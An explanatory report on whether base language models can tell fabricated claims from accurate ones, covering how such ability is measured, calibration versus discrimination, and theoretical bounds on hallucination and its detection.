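# Can a language model without fine-tuning tell fabricated content from accurate content?

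## What the question asks and how to measure an answer

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the program processes a very large collection of documents and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts well how each document continues. The result is a base model. Few people use base models directly, because companies usually train them further before releasing them as chat assistants.

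Language models, with or without fine-tuning, make fluent false statements, such as references to books that nobody wrote and dates that match no record. Whether a base model can tell these fabrications from accurate statements matters to anyone who reads its output, uses it to check other text, or has to judge a claim that it can do such checking. The answer depends heavily on what "tell" means, and researchers have used the word for several different things they measured.

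### How a base model reads and writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out. For an input x and a passage of T tokens:

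p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Pretraining fits these probabilities to the documents by lowering the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to a body of text. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the training documents counts for as much as a true one of the same length.

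The software generates text by sampling, which means drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/temperature and rescales them to sum to one. At temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperatures near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Temperature 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled at that setting in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, when they studied how well base models' answers match their probabilities.

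A chat assistant is a base model that has had post-training, in which developers train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. When someone types a question, an assistant answers it, while a base model continues the text, perhaps with an answer, more quiz questions or a complaint from another forum user. The right prompt narrows the range of likely continuations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, describes one such stock prompt: "A highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions." The question and its options followed, and the model could take the test with no change to its weights.

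"Without fine-tuning" means that the model's weights have not changed since pretraining. A user may still add instructions, solved examples or whole documents to the input. A researcher may also read the model's internal computations, since this does not change the weights. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, falls outside this definition because it fine-tunes existing models on about 90,000 synthetic examples to detect false output.

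In a paper, "without fine-tuning" may mean only that the researchers did no further training themselves. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers, reports using models "without any additional fine-tuning", but these were the "Instruct" versions of Llama and Mistral, which their developers had already post-trained. This report uses such results only as comparisons.

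### Four different abilities

A claim that a base model can distinguish true from invented content could mean any of these:

- When it writes, it writes only true content. A tester samples text and counts the false claims.
- It gives true claims higher probability than false ones. A tester feeds in both and compares the numbers, and the model writes nothing.
- It judges a claim correctly when asked. A tester shows the claim, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the answer "True", a measure known as P(True).
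- Its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, carry a signal that tracks truth. A tester trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read that signal.

A model can rank, judge or internally encode the truth and still write falsehoods. Suppose a model gives the correct date of a person's birthday a probability of 0.10 and spreads the rest evenly over the 364 other dates, at about 0.0025 each. The correct date ranks first and is about forty times as probable as any other, yet sampling at temperature 1 gives a wrong date nine times in ten. A temperature near zero would almost always produce the correct date here, but it would not help on a question where a wrong date ranks first.

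In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found an extreme form of the gap in three post-trained models. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, drew 1,000 answers to each, and ranked the answers with a probe. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on labelled examples, so the result shows that a trained probe can extract this information, but not that the model would use it when writing.

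A model can also avoid errors without being able to recognise a false claim. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites documents from an error-free collection. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of questions that the model attempted. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) ask for both accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the attempted ones.

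If a model fails when asked, that is also only weak evidence that it lacks the other abilities. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Truth in Contrast* that P(True) requires the model to express what it has learned through a fixed question format, and that prompting and post-training both affect how well this works. A base model may do badly because few of its training documents use a format like this.

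### What counts as fabricated content

Fabricated content here means a specific, plausible but false claim that the model produces without support in its training data or sources. In a typical case, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat assistants for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

Several neighbouring things look the same on the page:

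An honest error comes from the training documents, such as a misprinted date or a population figure that was right when it was written but is now out of date. Yona and colleagues use "honest mistakes" for false answers that the model gives with real confidence, whatever their origin. Their term can therefore include fabricated claims, which the definition here excludes.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), one of the best-known tests of truthfulness, consists of 817 questions written to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false beliefs that people commonly write down. One explanation it offers for the poor results of larger models is that they learn the distribution of human text better, errors included. A low score is thus poor evidence of fabrication, because a repeated misconception has many sources in human writing.

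Xu and colleagues use the category of fact fabrication for invented entities and invented claims about real ones, such as a made-up quotation. They exclude fiction that a user requested. The category depends on whether anyone can verify a claim, but some unverifiable claims are true. A tester who needs true and false labels therefore has to leave out unverifiable claims.

A model with no information about a person's birthday will still guess the right day about once in 365 tries. That guess is true, so it is not fabricated, but the model produced it the same way it produced the wrong ones. A signal that tracks missing support would flag the guess, while a signal that tracks truth would not. Researchers who report finding one of these signals have therefore not necessarily found the other.

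Most of the literature uses "hallucination" for some mixture of the above. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". Older work used "hallucination" mainly for output that contradicts a supplied text, such as a summary that departs from its article. This report is mainly about claims that contradict facts about the world.

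Support in the training data is hard to check because the data are enormous and often secret. Kim and colleagues propose a substitute test that needs only the model's answers. A tester rewords the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version brings out the correct answer, the information was available and the original error was a slip, which they call a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The label depends on which rewordings are tried, since an eleventh might succeed. The test is also less reliable when there are few plausible answers, because ten attempts at a question with two possible answers will usually include a correct one by luck.

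### Building a test that style cannot pass

A test of any of these abilities needs claims with reliable labels. If the truth of a claim changes over time, the claim also needs a date. If the model writes its own answers, the test needs a way to mark them, and a crude method can distort the result. *The Illusion of Progress* compared two ways of marking a post-trained Mistral model's answers to real search queries. One counted word overlap with a reference answer, and the other used a second language model as judge, which agreed much better with human markers. The detection method was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions. Its AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.852 when answers were marked by word overlap and 0.584 when they were marked by the judge model.

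False claims should resemble the true ones in everything except truth. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of scientific claims, uses a pipeline that negates a true statement or swaps one entity for another ("DNA" becomes "RNA"), then marks the altered words. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) has people answer questions whose answers they do not know. One respondent, asked about an American retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and described it in the vocabulary of financial regulation. Edited claims are easier to produce and differ from the truth at a known point, but invented ones are probably closer to what a model fabricates, because the people writing them did not start from the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues took their wrong answers from the tested model's own samples, reasoning that names drawn at random would be too easy to reject.

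Without such matching, a classifier can tell true answers from false ones better than chance by their surface features alone, as Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging by the Cover*. They reduced each answer in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 pairs of true and false answers, to six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and the variety of its vocabulary. A simple statistical classifier that saw only these six numbers, and not the question, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Most of its accuracy came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is partly because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, to which the correct reply is often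 "no".

HaluEval QA, a widely used set of accurate and hallucinated answers, is much worse. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973. A method that measured only length would seem very good at detecting false answers on this dataset.

Namjoo and colleagues repair a set by repeatedly removing the pairs that most reinforce the surface pattern. For TruthfulQA this leaves 476 pairs, on which the six features score 0.528, close to chance. They also tested trained classifiers on questions with misleading style cues, where the false answer was hedged and the true one blunt. A classifier based on a small Llama model got 26.7% right after training on the full set, far below chance, and 45.0% after training on the pruned set. Pruning helped, but that classifier still had not learned to recognise truth. A probe trained on unmatched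 claims also risks learning style instead of truth.

Style can hide a real signal as well as imitate one. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports experiments in which perplexity separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly when the style of the text was unrelated to the answer. Detection collapsed as style and answer became correlated.

A test's format can also give away the answer. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the original multiple-choice scoring computed each answer's probability separately. Many later users showed the model all the options together, which lets it pick the odd one out. For a base model, separate scoring prevents that shortcut and doesn't depend on the model's ability to follow a multiple-choice format.

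Finally, the claims must cover rare facts as well as famous ones. Yona and colleagues warn that standard tests rely on common misconceptions and well-known facts, which appear often in training text, and may understate errors on other facts. Their example of a rare fact is the American television station on which a Canadian reality series first aired. The true and false claims must also concern equally well-known subjects. If the true claims are about Paris and the false ones are about little-known villages, a score that measures only familiarity will appear to measure truth.

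### Calibration and discrimination

The scores a model or probe gives to claims should be checked separately for calibration and discrimination. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so about 70% of the claims given 0.7 should be true. Discrimination is how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half.

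Suppose there are 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Scorer A gives every claim 0.6. Scorer B uses two scores.

| Scorer | Score given | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. A's claims are true 60% of the time, and B's two groups are true 90% and 30% of the time. The AUROC compares each of the 60 true claims with each of the 40 false ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. Every pair is a tie for A, so its AUROC is 0.5. B ranks 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs correctly and 15 × 5 = 75 wrongly. The remaining 750 are ties, which count half each and add 375. B's AUROC is therefore 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81.

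A reader who keeps only the claims that B scored 0.9 cuts the share of false claims from 40% to 10%, but also discards 15 of the 60 true ones. The reader can't use A's scores this way, because they are correct for the set as a whole but don't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

Scores can also rank claims well but be inaccurate as probabilities. If B reported 0.99 and 0.8 in place of 0.9 and 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but only 30% of the claims scored 0.8 would be true. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of such gaps, groups claims by score and averages the difference between the score and the fraction of claims that are true. It is zero for both A and the original B, so it doesn't distinguish them. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), reflects both ranking and calibration.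 It is 0.24 for A and 0.15 for the original B, where lower is better.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether a model's scores match how often it is right. Yona and colleagues put discrimination first because a model cannot filter out its errors without it. For sorting true statements from invented ones, Yona and colleagues have the better case, because a monotone rescaling fitted on labelled claims can often correct miscalibrated scores but cannot make A's scores informative.

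Calibration also depends on the mix of claims in the test, as Nakkiran and colleagues stress in their definition. Suppose B scores a new batch of 20 true claims and 80 false ones and, as before, gives 0.9 to three quarters of the true claims and one eighth of the false ones. Then 15 true and 10 false claims score 0.9. B's AUROC is still 0.81, but a claim scored 0.9 now has a 60% chance of being true.

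## Why sampling mixes true and invented statements

Because the pretraining loss does not depend on truth, training rewards likely text, true or not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of the training process with a label stating that next-word prediction "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the argument with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction, but software that writes whole sentences from the same kind of prediction will mostly describe meals that never took place.

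The informal argument is incomplete. If every training document were true, a model that matched their distribution exactly would never write anything false. Models also learn spelling from the same objective, yet large models rarely misspell words. A full explanation has to show why a well-trained model produces falsehoods even when its training text contains no errors, which falsehoods it produces, and how often. Kalai and Vempala proved such a result for models that write without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues generalised it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026.

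### Producing valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For a question about someone's birthday, V contains the right date and perhaps "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates. A longer text belongs to E if it contains at least one falsehood. This is a strict standard for something like a biography. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the biography has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

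The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E, which is also the share of its samples that are errors. The proof assumes all training text is valid. Real training text contains falsehoods that a model can copy, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice.

They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. A fair coin decides where each test item comes from. On heads, the item comes from the training distribution and its correct label is "valid". On tails, the item is an error picked uniformly from E and its correct label is "error". The language model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. The rule labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly, then for any model:

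err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For a birthday, it is 1/364 if only the right date counts as valid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between the share of the model's own samples to which the model gives a probability above that threshold and the same share for the training text.

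The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately.

Suppose the model gives k errors a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each of them appears in the Is-It-Valid test with probability 1/(2|E|), so together they add k/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model generates one of them with probability at least k/|E|, so they contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Let b be the share of training text that scores at or below the threshold. All of it is valid and the classifier rejects all of it, which adds b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model gives texts at or below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors therefore have a total probability of at least b − δ − |V|/|E|.

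Adding the two parts gives err ≥ k/|E| + b − |V|/|E| − δ. Since k/|E| + b = 2 · err_iiv, this is the inequality above.

The inequality is nearly tight for a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is therefore wrong only about the true birthday, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is in A, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

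The inequality also implies that a calibrated base model that wrote no errors would separate valid text from random errors almost perfectly by its probabilities alone. Random errors are easier to reject than the closely matched false claims in a good test, so even this would show only a modest ability to recognize false content.

Classification can fail because facts are missing or because the model is poor. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both prompts. The right continuation is "her mind" in one case and "his mind" in the other, so the model errs at least half the time when the two prompts are equally common. A model that uses more context corrects this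 mistake without any new facts, but no change of design can supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

### Why training keeps δ small

The lower bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show why the cross-entropy loss pushes δ down. For example, a model might give A a total probability of only 50% when 60% of training text falls in A. Multiplying the probability of every text in A by 1.5, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, raises A's total to 60% and lowers the average loss by about 0.02.

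In general, δ equals how steeply the loss changes with this multiplier. Whenever δ is above zero, some multiplier lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero in any model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

A model that only recites its training documents can avoid errors despite the bound because its δ is large. It gives no probability to valid texts missing from its sample, so it gives too much probability to A. Its loss is also infinite on any document outside the sample, which makes it useless as a predictor of text.

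A small δ is a weak condition, because a model that gives every plausible text the same probability satisfies it without having learned anything. The 2026 version also cites a formal proof that minimising this loss leads to calibration, although Kalai and Vempala note that the proof is for a different architecture and a different notion of calibration. Better support comes from the empirical results OpenAI published for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues cite. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

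### Facts that appear only once

An estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 turns the inequality into a prediction about particular kinds of fact. The estimate gives the probability that the next item in a series will be new.

Take N training examples and remove one at random. The chance that its fact is absent from the rest is exactly the singleton rate, the share of examples whose fact appears once. Since the removed example is like a fresh draw, the singleton rate estimates the chance that the next example will contain an unseen fact. This chance is the missing mass. In symbols, if fact i has probability μᵢ, the two expected values are:

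expected singleton rate = Σ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)^(N−1)

expected missing mass = Σ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)^N

They differ by at most 1/N.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in other data would help to predict. In their model, chance sets each right answer independently of all the others. If a person is missing from the training data, nothing the model has learned bears on that person's birthday. Suppose the Is-It-Valid rule accepts a fraction f of the 365 dates. It then wrongly rejects the right date with probability 1 − f and wrongly accepts a random wrong date with probability f. The average of the two is one half for any f, so the classifier does no better than a coin on missing people. Twice its error rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate, sr. With at least 99% probability over the facts and the training sample:

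err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 above it allows for two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term covers bad luck in the sample. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20 and δ = 0, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling luck | Lower bound on the error rate |
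|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

The bound is close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and, for other questions, guesses evenly among all possible answers. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.20, this model's error rate is at most about 20.1%.

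This memorising model makes no mistakes about facts that appeared once (singletons), because it has memorised them. All its errors concern people who never appeared. Singletons matter because someone with the training data can count them, but not the facts that the data missed. A real model may also forget facts that it saw only once, which would add errors.

The earlier bound of Kalai and Vempala has the same form but is much looser for birthdays. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, where the later bound subtracts 2/|E|. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, that term is 0.82, so a singleton rate of 0.20 gives no bound, however large the dataset. The earlier bound works better for facts like the one about the tuna sandwich, where people, foods, places and days combine into an enormous number of false alternatives.

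Both papers predict that models make far more errors on some kinds of fact than on others. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound on errors about them is zero, and in practice models rarely get them wrong. Many people's dates of birth and death, however, may appear only in a single obituary. Kalai and Vempala also distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. A model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, so they see no statistical reason for it to fail on unseen cases.

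References to books and articles fit the prediction badly. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat them in many places, so few should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data would. If so, the singleton rate alone can badly underestimate how often a model fabricates.

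### What sampling throws away

If a model assigns equal probability to all 365 dates for a missing birthday, its probabilities can't identify the right date, and an AUROC computed on them would be 0.5. The whole distribution still shows that the model has no answer, because the highest probability is only 0.3%, whereas for a well-known birthday nearly all the probability is on one date.

When a model writes someone's birthday, sampling draws one date from the model's probability distribution over dates. The sentence "She was born on 14 March" looks the same whether the date had a probability of 0.99 or 0.003. A temperature near zero doesn't help, because the software then prints the most probable date even if it is only slightly more probable than the others. A low temperature also hides a clue that the date is invented, since repeated draws from an even distribution at temperature 1 would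 usually give different dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

Suppose the earlier model, which memorises what it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise, is asked for 100 birthdays, 80 of which were in its training data. It prints 80 correct dates and 20 guesses, nearly all of them false. Its error rate is about 20%, as the theory requires. Yet it gives each memorised date a probability of 1 and each guessed date a probability of 0.0027. A reader who could see these probabilities could discard every fabricated date and lose only any guesses that happened to be correct.

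The lower bound therefore applies to text sampled from a calibrated model. It doesn't rule out using the model's probabilities to find the fabrications afterwards. In this idealised case, those probabilities separate supported answers from guesses almost perfectly, although they can't supply the 20 missing birthdays.

The signal is less clear in real models. For an unknown person, a model may favor the birthday of someone famous with a similar name, and an answer that can be worded in many ways has its probability split among those wordings. An even spread can also mean that a question has many correct answers. The theory does not determine how much of the ideal signal remains in real base models, so this has to be measured.

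### Tests and extensions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on models small enough to control completely. Their facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew each training set of 10,000 examples from a distribution that repeated some facts more than others, which let them set the singleton rate. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and generated 10,000 statements with each model.

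As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A final share below 100% is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship better than the explanation for it, because a bigram model chooses the year after a genre from any film of that genre in its data. Many of its false statements therefore combine parts of true statements about different films. A better model would avoid some of these errors without seeing more facts.

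Miao and Kearns also tested the role of calibration by keeping the singleton rate fixed and giving extra weight to a few of the training examples. Extra weight on 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the rate of false statements in some cases and made the models less calibrated, which is consistent with the theory. The drawback is that such a model writes the favoured facts more often than they occur in the data.

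The same test was also run on fine-tuned models, which serve here only as a comparison. Repeating 5% of the examples late in training reduced false output by about 40% in T5-Small, which has a separate component for reading its input. In two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to current base models, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition is therefore not a dependable remedy.

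Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that losing calibration helps a model avoid false statements only if the model also stops producing new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. In their framework, which they take from Kalai and Vempala, every training statement is true, so any false statement must come from outside the training data.

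They make two assumptions. At most K statements are true, out of a far larger number of possible ones. And given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are U unseen statements, each is then true with a probability of at most K/U, whichever ones the model favours. On average, at most that fraction of the model's new statements can be true. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − d for any d between K/U and 1:

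false output rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(dU))

If there are 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, then with 95% probability (d = 0.05), at least 98% of what the model adds to its training data is false. The result does not require the model to be calibrated, and its formula does not include the size of the training set.

A second theorem gives a bound that holds with more certainty. With probability at least 1 − K/U, the false output rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If the model spreads its new statements thinly, most of them are false because so few statements are true. If it concentrates on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false because nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones.

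Das and Srivastava tested the link with models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share they rejected closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about fabrication because the judges only assessed whether the text read like a review and did not check its claims.

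These results depend mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption suits birthdays but fails wherever a model can infer something new. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption a model could discover almost nothing. They add a set of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected ratio of true statements (discoveries) to false ones that a model draws from this set then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces on average one discovery for each falsehood. If the chances range from 10% to 30%, it produces on average between one discovery per nine falsehoods and three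 per seven.

They also prove that the singleton rate limits how many discoveries a calibrated model can make. In their experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on datasets with higher singleton rates made more discoveries. These models had further training, so the result is again only a comparison. The theory implies that a filter that rejects every statement without direct support in the training data also rejects the model's correct inferences.

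### Is fabrication inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to every other question and never fabricate anything. This is consistent with their inequality because such a program is badly calibrated. Suppose that training text answers a question 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always says "I don't know" gives that reply a probability of 1 instead of 0.1, so δ is 0.9, and the inequality no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while making calibration worse.

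Adding more expressions of doubt to the training text would not solve the problem by itself. A calibrated model reproduces how often people answer a question with "I don't know", and that rate may not match the gaps in the model's own data. The memorising model from the supplement would abstain on 10% of questions like the one above and, whenever the answer was missing, guess on the rest.

Kalai and colleagues write about base models, but their proof applies to a distribution of outputs. A user can change that distribution without changing the model's weights, for example by discarding low-probability answers. The new distribution need not be calibrated, so the proof no longer implies a high error rate. The phrase "inevitable for base models" is therefore accurate for plain sampling at temperature 1, but not for every use of a base model.

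Others have argued on broader grounds that hallucination is inevitable. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, traces the formal debate to a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. They proved that for any language model there is a possible set of correct answers against which the model makes infinitely many errors. Bowen Xu accepts the theorem but doubts its relevance. It counts every kind of error as a hallucination, and it requires infinitely many inputs, whereas real inputs and outputs have a limited length. It also allows only one correct answer to each question, so "I don't know" counts as an error.

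Suzuki and colleagues (2025) replied to the same theorem with an argument about probability, which Bowen Xu also summarises. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, given enough good data and suitable algorithms. This is compatible with the theorem, because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make errors in use if those inputs almost never occur.

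The singleton bound is more useful than either for someone reading a base model's output, since it shows that "enough data" would have to cover nearly every fact people ask about. That is realistic for capitals but not for obituaries. Kalai and Vempala note that in many naturally skewed collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

Bowen Xu argues that a system in an open world meets new tasks and conditions that may not resemble its past data. He separates false memorization, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalization, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. More training can correct the first, but he considers the second unavoidable. He also rejects always abstaining as a solution, because a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2, even though the answer is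 not in its records.

His disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is therefore partly about what to expect of a model. They show that a system can avoid fabrication by declining to answer, and he replies that a system that declines everything new is not worth having. Both points hold, but they apply to different facts. Declining to work out 1\*2 loses a correct answer, while declining to guess an unrecorded birthday gives up a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

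Bowen Xu extends the argument to any second model trained to detect false output. Such a detector must also generalise to new cases, so he thinks it only moves the problem to the detector. His argument is persuasive when the detector has no more information than the model that wrote the text, but a detector that can look up a birthday in a register of births has less need to generalise.

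## Whether accurate text alone can teach a model to spot false text

A detector that can't look facts up has to learn what is true from examples. Pretraining mostly supplies statements that aren't labelled true or false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that true statements alone are usually not enough, even for a detector with unlimited time and computing power, and that adding labelled false statements makes detection possible.

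### The detection game

The proof treats a possible world as a set of statements, namely those that are true in it. A detector starts with a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and plays a game against an adversary:

1. The adversary secretly picks one world from the list as the real one. It also picks the set of statements that the language model can output.
2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement that is true in the real world. It may repeat statements, but every true statement must appear eventually.
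3. The detector may ask a finite number of questions about whether a statement is true in a particular world on the list, or whether the model can output it.
4. The detector announces whether the model hallucinates, which here means that the model can output at least one statement that is false in the real world. Nobody tells the detector whether it was right.

The detector succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some step onwards. It does not have to identify when it has reached that step.

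For example, let the statements be the whole numbers from 1 upwards. In one possible world, all of them are true. In each of the others, only the numbers from 1 to n are true, for some n. The model outputs every one of these numbers, so it makes no errors in the first world and some in every other.

If the largest number so far is 7, the detector can't tell whether the true numbers stop at 7 or go on forever. Further examples may raise the largest number, but the same uncertainty remains. An adversary can therefore defeat any detector. It shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports that the model makes errors. A successful detector must eventually do so, because 1 may be the only true number. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector reports an error again, then 3, and so on. If the detector stops reporting errors at some number, it fails in the case where the true numbers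 end there. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the model makes no errors, yet the detector has reported an error infinitely many times.

A detector given labelled false examples can assume the model makes no errors until it sees one. If the detector learns that 8 is false, it knows the model makes errors, because the model outputs 8. If all the numbers are true, the detector never sees a false example, and its assumption is right from the start.

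### Which worlds a detector can handle

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible for exactly those lists of worlds that allow identification in the limit. In that older task, a learner sees the same true statements and must name the real world correctly from some step on.

One half of the proof is simple. A detector that can identify the real world compares the model's outputs with it, checking one more possible statement at each step. The detector eventually reaches any false statement the model can output.

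For the other half, a learner uses a working detector to identify the real world from a list of candidates. It treats each candidate as if it were a model's output. If a candidate lacks some true statement, that statement eventually appears among the examples and rules the candidate out. If a candidate contains all the true statements and some false ones, no true example can rule it out, but the detector will eventually flag it as containing hallucinations. The learner names the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

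Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a list of worlds allows identification exactly when each world has a finite "tell-tale" set of true statements that no strictly smaller world on the list fully contains. The list of whole-number worlds fails this condition because any finite set of numbers has a largest member, m, and the world that stops at m contains the whole set.

Many other lists fail too. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the example of the regular languages, which are among the simplest collections in computer science. Each is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives another example, in which one world contains all the integers and each of the others lacks a single integer. A detector given a million integers but not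 7 can't determine whether 7 is false or hasn't come up yet.

Writing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of infinite worlds, an algorithm can learn to produce new true statements and eventually stop making errors. With the integers, it can always add one to the largest number it has seen and output the result. If the missing number is 7, every output is correct once an example above 7 has appeared, so the algorithm never has to work out which number is missing.

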